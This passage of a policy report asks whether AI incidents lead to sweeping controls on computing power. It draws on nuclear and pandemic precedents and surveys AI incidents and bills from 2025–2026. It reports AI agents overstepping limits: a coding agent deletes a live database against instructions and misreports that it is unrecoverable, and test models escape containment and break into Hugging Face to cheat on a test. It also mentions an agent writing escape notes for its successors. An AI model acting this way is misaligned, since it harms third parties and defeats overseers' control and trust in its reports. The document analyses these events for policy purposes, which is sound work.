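The two sides argue from different precedents. People who expect a strong response to an AI accident often cite Three Mile Island, a 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. It had no detectable effect on anyone's physical health, but many blame it for ending the construction of new American reactors. People who expect little response cite COVID-19, which killed millions but did not at first lead to new limits on research with dangerous viruses.

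Both precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. Orders for American reactors had collapsed years before the accident. Governments responded to the pandemic with extremely broad emergency rules, but did much less to prevent another one.

### The argument from blame

AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. A common argument in 2022 was that warning shots would not help, because COVID-19 had killed millions of people and governments still neglected pandemics. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, LessWrong user lc (2022) replied that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was a better comparison. No deaths have been conclusively linked to that accident, but lc says anti-nuclear activists then won rules so strict that new American plants became uneconomic.

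lc argued that a pandemic looks like a natural event, so voters find only dull institutional failures behind it, whereas after a reactor accident they can blame a company and an industry. If the press could blame a large technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research.

This argument concerns a disaster that kills millions, but its main precedent, Three Mile Island, did almost no measurable harm. If that accident is a fair guide, deaths are not needed and a minor incident might be enough to trigger sweeping controls. Few people who cite it go that far. One commenter on lc's post expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but worried that a small one would not, and thought small ones were more likely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cites Three Mile Island, but it warns of a "large-scale AI disaster".

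Another commenter noted that nuclear regulation had mostly spared the military, and imagined a rule that stopped the public from buying AI chips while the leading labs continued their work. Such a rule would sound severe, but it would not be a sweeping control on computing power.

### The argument from an easier case

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, regarded the pandemic as a practice run. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) recalls urging people early in 2021 to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, such as gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. By the time he wrote, he thought those people had achieved "approximately nothing".

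He thought a ban on gain-of-function research should have been much easier to win than limits on AI. A pandemic had just shown what a virus could do, and he described the interests behind the research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments failed to ban the research, they would also fail to limit AI.

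Readers countered that governments acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, and acted before any disaster when they repaired computers for the year 2000 and began tracking asteroids. One reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found it easy to influence. Soares had some sympathy for the idea that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis, and so more persuasive, but doubted they would make much difference.

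But Soares was asking whether governments would respond sensibly, while the prediction in this report requires only that they respond broadly. If a government banned most large training runs for two years, and developers then resumed them with no better safety methods, Soares would call this a failure, but it would confirm the prediction. The response lc had in mind was roughly like this, costly and partly for show. When a commenter wrote that a warning shot would not suddenly make civilization handle advanced AI well, lc agreed. Soares and lc therefore disagree less about the quality of government than their titles suggest.

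### What happened at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, but control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam, and the operators, misled by other instruments, cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted.

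On the third day, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. According to PBS, 140,000 people fled the area within days, far more than he had advised to go.

Officials were frightened too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might burn or explode. *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, recounts that some of the commissioners were ready to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles. Then experts agreed that the bubble couldn't burn because it contained no free oxygen. The inquiry into the bubble had begun with a rough calculation by the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, whose colleagues trusted his technical judgment. "I didn't know as much as they thought I did," he joked later. An AI regulator with few specialists could make the same sort of mistake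 and become alarmed about a danger that didn't exist.

The radiation did very little harm. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that about two million people received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. A group of federal experts projected less than one additional cancer death among everyone living within 50 miles.

The accident was minor in its effect on health, but it wrecked a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup lasted until 1993. Like the closure of Gatwick, it is at or somewhat beyond the upper limit of what counts as "minor". An AI incident would have to frighten a whole region for days to be comparable, and a coding agent that deletes a company's records is unlikely to do that.

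### A pause in licensing

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Overall Conclusion* called for "fundamental changes" in the NRC and, to the extent that the companies it studied were typical, in the nuclear industry. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, six of the twelve members also voted to ask Carter to ban the construction of new plants until the reforms were in place. The motion fell short of a majority because Kemeny, who had supported other versions of a ban, abstained.

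Carter would probably have refused a moratorium on nuclear power. The revolution in Iran had just shown the danger of relying on imported oil, and each reactor could replace 35,000 barrels a day. Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, said the country did not have "the luxury" of abandoning nuclear power or "imposing a lengthy moratorium". A president who wanted AI development to continue after an incident could make a similar argument, citing competition with China.

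The NRC had already decided to stop issuing licenses and construction permits while it tightened its safety rules. Carter endorsed the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* records no new full-power operating licenses in 1979 and two in 1980.

This pause comes closer to the prediction than any other case so far. An accident that killed nobody led a government to stop a domestic industry from expanding within months. But the pause was brief, and most existing reactors kept running. The NRC could order it without a new law because every reactor already needed a federal license, whereas AI training runs need no such license.

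The lasting reforms were also extensive. The accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other event, according to NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. The agency required better equipment and operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. Plants had to rehearse their emergency plans, and companies set up an institute to inspect one another. None of these reforms limited how many reactors the country could have. They resemble AI testing and incident reporting more than a cap on computing power.

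### Did the accident end reactor building?

Safety rules can stop an industry without banning anything if they make its product too expensive. The Energy Information Administration's figures show that American nuclear power's trouble began before the safety rules that many people blame for stopping it.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1971 | 138 | 0 | 84 |
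| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 45 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| 1985–2003 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

US utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They placed their last two orders in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

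*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), an earlier version of Koomey and Hultman's analysis, explains why. Until the early 1970s electricity use grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks growth fell to about 3%, and doubling would take more than twenty years. Utilities normally kept 15 to 20% more generating capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Around the time of the accident, interest rates reached about 20%, a serious problem for companies that had to borrow for years before a plant earned anything. A 1978 law also helped independent companies compete with the utilities. Koomey and Hultman add that building costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, without a comparable accident.

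The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have led utilities to abandon a larger share of their unfinished reactors. From 1974 to 1978 they cancelled 46, under 30% of the roughly 160 unfinished at the start of 1974. From 1980 to 1984 they cancelled 54, about 45% of the roughly 120 left by 1980. High interest rates in those later years may also explain some of the rise.

Other researchers blame the accident much more. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* concludes that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Taken literally, the claim about the fleet is wrong. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun. Nor can the accident have caused the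 collapse in orders, which began four or five years earlier. It may have helped prevent a later revival, though nobody can say whether one would otherwise have come.

So lc was right that an accident with almost no victims can transform regulation, but wrong to treat that regulation as the main reason new plants weren't built. The economic history also suggests that a moderate AI rule might have a sweeping effect if demand was falling and loans were expensive. A requirement that delayed a data center by a year could then end the project, whereas it would cost a profitable developer some money.

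### What changed after COVID-19

Governments responded to the pandemic with sweeping controls, so it is poor evidence that they don't respond to disasters. Within weeks of the first large outbreaks, many closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, measures far more burdensome than a limit on AI training. Most lasted months or a few years, because governments meant them to stop an outbreak already under way. Similarly, a government might order data centers to shut down while a dangerous AI system was spreading, then let them restart once engineers had contained it.

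Efforts to prevent another pandemic fared worse. In the United States, a proposal for $30 billion of pandemic preparedness funding dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, though someone replying to Soares pointed out that Congress was still considering smaller sums. In 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but it is weak on enforcement and the United States did not join.

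Soares's example, gain-of-function research, has a longer history than his post covers. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed several safety lapses, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. Nobody fell ill. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until December 2017. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2011, so the lapses added to an existing dispute. Still, a few harmless incidents led to a pause in research, while the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions, did not lead to another for years.

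In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order came then because there was a new president. It came far too late to count as a response within two years, but it does weaken the claim that the pandemic changed nothing.

Both pauses worked through federal funding, which a president can often withhold without a new law. The largest AI developers mostly spend private money, so a president could not stop their training runs this way.

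Blame also played a part, as lc suggested. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. People who believed in a natural origin had little reason to see the pandemic as an argument against laboratory research. This dispute made Soares's easier case more difficult than he allowed. An AI accident with a disputed cause would present the same problem, and the developer would have good reason to prolong the dispute.

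### When crises produce rules

Some researchers have compared several crises to find out why only some of them lead to rules. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, examine the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting international rules under four conditions:

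- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- It harms all the major powers about equally.
- It falls in a field whose experts people already trust.
- Institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

On their account, the financial crisis met these conditions. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks had emergency powers. Governments then tightened bank regulation in ways that still apply. Under one new scheme, regulators score the world's most important banks, and a bank that passes a threshold must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision. This is a rare example of binding limits on large, legitimate companies, and it resembles proposals to regulate the developers of the biggest AI models. But these limits followed more than $2 trillion in losses, so they are not a precedent for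 sweeping controls after a minor incident.

WannaCry has more in common with the AI incidents people usually imagine. It was malicious software used to lock files and demand payment, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures because staff could not open patient records. That evening an independent researcher stopped the software from spreading by buying a domain name. The attack cost about $8 billion worldwide, too much to call minor. Britain responded by centralizing how it handles cyber emergencies, and there was little new international regulation. The response did not restrict who could own computers or how powerful they could be, and such a rule would have seemed absurd because the fix was so simple.

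The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 supports the point about existing institutions. An explosion at a Soviet reactor killed about 30 people within three months and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, countries on both sides of the Cold War had agreed on two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had members from both sides and staff who could draft the texts. The treaties covered warning other countries of an accident and providing help after one, but they did not limit the building of reactors.

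Nuclear accidents led to national shutdowns in Europe. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. Germany decided to close all of its own after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, even though the radiation harmed nobody in Germany. These are the best examples of sweeping controls on domestic technology after an accident, but neither accident was minor. Germany also had a plan ready, since an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power and Chancellor Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out only months before Fukushima.

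The hole in the ozone layer led to sweeping controls without an accident. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In May 1985, two months after countries signed a framework treaty, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery added urgency to talks already under way, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. They later agreed to end it. The chemical company DuPont, which had opposed regulation, could also expect to sell substitutes. AI developers have no such substitute for advanced chips, so they would have much less reason to drop their opposition.

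### The problem with famous cases

Three crises cannot show which of four conditions matter, because if each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. Chatham House also chose its three crises partly for the diversity of the responses, so they are weak evidence of how often a crisis leads to a rule. It concludes from the financial crisis that harm to all the major powers offers the best prospects for comprehensive rules, but from WannaCry that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones. Both could be true, but three cases are too few to tell.

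A longer list can have the same fault. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes 12 cases from the history of technology, with the harm each one did and the policies that followed. Only COVID-19 and extreme weather lack a clear policy result. That success rate means little, because the research group looked for events that activists had used to push for important policies. The list includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody but added to the unease behind Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. Dolly's case shows that a harmless event can contribute to a broad rule, but the list can't show how often that happens.

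Famous cases can mislead forecasters. Suppose that 200 alarming accidents occur and four lead to sweeping rules, a rate of 2%. If historians remember only those four and one famous accident that led to no such rules, the rate among remembered cases is 80%. Forecasters who studied only the remembered cases would overestimate the rate by a factor of 40, however carefully they examined each one.

Nuclear power also has forgotten accidents. In October 1966 fuel partly melted in Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, but nobody was hurt. The next year utilities ordered 29 reactors, more than in any earlier year. A fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama drew more notice, and Koomey and Hultman list it among the events that wore down public trust in the industry. By 1979 the anti-nuclear movement was large, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, opened 12 days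 before the accident at Three Mile Island. This accumulated distrust may explain much of that accident's effect, as the friction model would suggest.

The focus on international agreements creates a different bias, which may make domestic controls look less likely than they are. One government can impose sweeping compute controls on its own, whereas a treaty needs rival governments to agree, so it matters a great deal whether a crisis harms them equally. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and produced no treaty, but it led to a halt in licensing and a thorough overhaul of American nuclear safety.

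## What did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 change?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Nobody died, the damage was limited, and members of Congress responded within days, so this is the most direct test of the prediction so far. By early December, neither Congress nor the White House had responded to the break-in by limiting the computing power of American developers. A draft bill in Congress and a proposal in California could lead to such a limit, but the relevant parts of both deal with AI systems that help build their successors, which was not the problem in July.

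### Most incidents lead nowhere

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and had told the agent to change nothing. The agent wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin restored it, Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company changed its product to separate test data from real data. The technology press covered the story widely, but no legislature took it up. Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this case well, since the problem looked fixed before any official had a reason to act on it.

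Incidents of this size are common. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. They ranged from fake videos and scams to chatbots that gave harmful answers. If ten of them led to a hearing or an official inquiry, which seems a high estimate, the rate would be about 4%. The rate for all incidents is probably lower, because companies keep many failures private.

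Some kinds of incident contributed to laws in 2025, but only after many similar cases. In May the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, after several families blamed chatbots for the suicides of teenagers. The chatbot cases weren't minor, because they involved deaths. Both laws regulate how people and companies use AI rather than the hardware it runs on.

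In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay of August 2026, recounts how the news made front pages and then faded. The strongest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

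An attack on the Mexican government did far more damage and drew less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine agencies, including the tax and election authorities, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, so the incident was too damaging to call minor. In May the security firm Dragos reported that attackers had also used Claude to break into a large Mexican water utility. Claude identified the systems that run the physical equipment as a target without being asked, but the attackers did not reach them.

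The essay suggests that officials pay attention to incidents when someone with authority says they matter. Anthropic published a prominent report on the Chinese campaign, whereas lesser-known security firms provided the details of the Mexican case. This is plausible, but the victims in Mexico also had no representatives in the US Congress, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires harm to a place or group that can organize around it. Either way, the amount of harm is a poor guide to the American response, because the break-in that later alarmed Congress did much less damage than the Mexican one.

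### The White House changed course before the break-in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the American policy debate to that announcement. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and their main effort on the subject had been to override state safety laws. After the announcement, they began to treat advanced models as a security problem.

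Mythos had also caused an incident. During testing, it got out of its restricted environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. But Anthropic described this deep in a 244-page technical document, and few people outside the field noticed. Officials seem to have reacted to what the model could do rather than to the incident. If so, a product announcement did more to change federal policy than any AI accident up to that point.

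In early June, an executive order set up a voluntary program for developers to have the government review advanced models before release. Within days, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding state laws so broadly made it harmful on balance.

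Both the order and the draft came almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, which therefore cannot have caused them.

### How export law took two models offline

The toughest federal action of the year also came in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model would then identify security flaws and show how to exploit them.

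The controls applied only to foreign nationals. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic put the models back online.

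This is the best evidence from 2026 that a harmless event can bring a fast, binding response. Researchers had shown that a safeguard could fail, which counts as an incident under Ortega's broad definition, but nobody had reported an attack. The government acted without a new law and without waiting for public alarm, much as Britain did with its secret order to Apple.

However, the controls lasted less than a month and restricted access only to finished models, leaving Anthropic free to train new ones. Export law would be an awkward way to restrict training, because it covers foreign buyers and foreign users, and an American company training a model on its own chips in Virginia is neither. It may still affect some domestic development, since a rule on foreigners' access to training methods could disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreigners.

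OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) cites legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for frontier models and raise serious due-process problems. An administration that can remove a model from the market this way has less need to ask Congress for new powers after an incident.

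### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models got out of the test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. They took tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed.

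Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI tightened the security of its test environment, which slowed its research somewhat.

The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, it suggested that worse could happen, and the public and most officials learned of it within a few days of each other. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data. They also cited reports of earlier warning signs inside the company, including an agent that had written notes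 for its successors about getting out of OpenAI's systems.

Birkland's condition of rarity held for only nine days. On July 30 Anthropic began disclosing similar cases, which it had found by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement, and by September 9 it had reported four. Meta disclosed one on August 6, and in September The Indian Express reported the same problem at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

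The repetition of these incidents probably helped to keep public attention on the issue, although repetition can also make an event less newsworthy. A single developer can blame one faulty configuration, as Birkland's account of issue containment would predict, but that explanation is harder to accept when four leading developers have had the same kind of accident.

### Was a kill switch the wrong remedy?

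Two bills appeared on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The sponsors had developed it as part of their Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), so its timing doesn't show that it was a response to the break-in. An analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that the bill would allow the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models.

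The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They named the break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office.

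The bill would fine a company without a kill switch up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. According to Klonick, it covers models that took at least $100 million of computing power to train, at companies with $500 million in AI revenue. At the maximum fine, a company of that size would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The bill uses training cost only to decide which models it covers, so it is a model-level control.

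The sponsors probably had much of the bill ready before Hugging Face's announcement, since they could hardly have designed it in the week that followed. They probably used the break-in as an opportunity to introduce it, as policy entrepreneurs do in Kingdon's theory.

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks a kill switch solves the wrong problem. Klonick argues that OpenAI presented its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models were, when it had lowered their safeguards, built a test environment they could escape, and exposed another company to harm. The security specialist Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, legislators who accept OpenAI's version will regulate as if the models were unstoppable, although the evidence points to an ordinary company that cut corners.

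Klonick would require companies to report incidents and let independent auditors check how they contain and test their models, and would make the companies liable for harm to third parties. These rules would apply inside the laboratories, where the break-in began and which most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover. Klonick also warns that poorly chosen rules would be hard to undo. Cookie notices on websites, for example, have survived for years although they achieve little.

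Supporters of the bill had already made their main argument when Lieu and Moran introduced it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that a company could shut down a powerful system that causes serious harm or "slips out of human control". Moran said AI should keep advancing and the aim was to make sure people could still control it. Neither argument depends on what went wrong at OpenAI, so both would apply even if human error caused the incident.

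Klonick is right that a kill switch would have done little about this incident. Somebody has to notice a problem before using the switch, and the models had taken tens of thousands of actions before anyone noticed. Incident reporting and checks on test environments would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in or catching it sooner. But a kill switch doesn't rule out these measures, and the Kill Switch Act would also require companies to report safety incidents.

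Anthropic's cases, which became public only after Klonick's article, complicate the claim that the companies were the whole problem. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says it told its models they were in a simulation when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That was the company's mistake, but the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, behavior Anthropic judged misaligned. Better containment would have prevented the harm, though better-behaved models might also have avoided it.

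Both sides of this argument have similar implications for the prediction about computing power. If the company failed, the obvious response is to regulate how companies test models, and if the model escaped control, regulators can require a way to stop it. Neither diagnosis implies that training runs must be smaller. That would follow only from the further belief that more capable models will be too dangerous to build at all. Some activists did draw this conclusion. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, used the break-in to renew a call for an international ban on superintelligence.

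### Talks, a new name and a deadline for auditors

In September the Senate seemed close to acting. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Three days later Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, complained in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress risked being "asleep at the wheel". He cited developers who had lost control of their AI agents, but also industry executives' warnings and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. By early December the talks had not led to a major bipartisan Senate bill.

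On September 29 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The name change restricts nobody, but it may affect AI's policy image. The new term presents the technology as a national triumph, but campaigners such as Miotti also use it for what they want to ban.

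A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, then gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This is close to one of Klonick's proposals. Congress had not passed a law to back the deadline, so enforcement appears to depend on the companies' cooperation and whatever other pressure the administration can apply, such as the export controls it used in June.

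The companies prepared proposals too. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the AI policy window looked wide open, and feared that passing the bill could "slam it shut". In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, an institution that makes small responses along the way takes longer to make a large one, which suggests a similar risk. A developer that expects strict rules eventually may therefore benefit from supporting mild ones early.

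### Three bills in December

By early December 2026 Congress had three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find the same basic structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would organize testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a large change from the three-year override in the June draft.

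The bills differ most in how much a developer would have to do before releasing a model:

- FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Independent organizations would check the models, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- MONITOR would create a licensing system, in which developers need approval for each release. It also relies on independent organizations. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.
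- SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It is also the slowest, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

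None of the three bills is likely to pass in its present form. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should bring more hearings. But a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

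### Could the SAFE draft lead to a cap on computing power?

One clause in the SAFE draft goes beyond testing and release. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits. These could apply to how fast capabilities grow or to "inputs to the development of frontier models".

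Computing power is one of those inputs, so on a plain reading the office could require a company to state a maximum size for its training runs and stay below it. Low enough limits on every leading developer would amount to a sweeping compute control. The clause also lets the office require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think it could use that power to in effect ban fully automated AI research.

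A limit on growth could be severe even if it sounded generous. Suppose a company's largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator let the company double that each year, its largest run could use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. If the company would have quadrupled the size each year without the limit, it would have reached 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, eight times as much.

But the clause might never produce a cap. The office could limit capabilities but not inputs. Companies might also get to propose their own limits, since the clause has them "specify" the bounds, and they would choose ones they could easily meet. Companies would probably also challenge a cap in court. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance, and a company would argue that the general word "inputs" isn't clear enough. A legislature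 that wanted a cap to survive this challenge would name computing power in the text.

The clause still matters. If a law like SAFE were in force, a regulator could limit training runs after a later incident without waiting for new legislation, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its control over licenses after Three Mile Island.

### California's more direct proposal

California lawmakers went further than Congress on December 7, 2026, when state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill is part of a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the bill would limit the computing resources that developers can use to build self-improving systems. Developers would report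 each month how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing the technology, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The governor's emergency services office could also limit the deployment of frontier models.

Of the proposals from these months, this one comes closest to the prediction. It would be binding, it targets computing power, and it applies to American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. Whether the limit would be sweeping depends on how the bill defines self-improvement. AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so a broad definition could cover much of their research. A narrow one might cover only experiments without human supervision.

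The limit would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to find out whether each cluster was helping to build a better model or serving customers. The monthly reports are meant to address this. A developer might also move the restricted work to another state if the law did not apply there.

The bill is still far from becoming law, and the legislature will begin work on it in January 2027. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports it. He has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. His lawsuit does not depend on a new AI law.

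### How much did the incidents cause?

| Response | Status in December 2026 | Voluntary or binding | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing after the Chinese hacking campaign, late 2025 | Over | No rule | None |
| Executive order on testing before release, June | In force | Voluntary | Models |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Lifted the same month | Binding | Models |
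| OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 Sol | Over | Voluntary, at the government's request | Models |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Proposed | Binding if passed | Models |
| Letters from attorneys general and House members, August | Sent | No new rule | One company |
| Order on the term "super intelligence", September | In force | No limit on developers | None |
| SI Force deadline for hiring auditors | Due December 31 | Apparently voluntary | Developers' safety practices |
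| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Pending | Binding if the state wins | One company |
| FRONTIER Act, July, since revised | Proposed | Binding if passed | Models |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Draft | Binding if passed | Models, possibly training compute |
| MONITOR Act, December | Proposed | Binding if passed | Models |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, December | Proposed | Binding if passed | Compute for self-improvement, and models |

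The letters and the California lawsuit are clearly responses to the break-in at Hugging Face, which probably also explains the timing of the Kill Switch Act. The release of more capable models better explains the executive order, the export controls and the core of the FRONTIER Act, which all predate the break-in.

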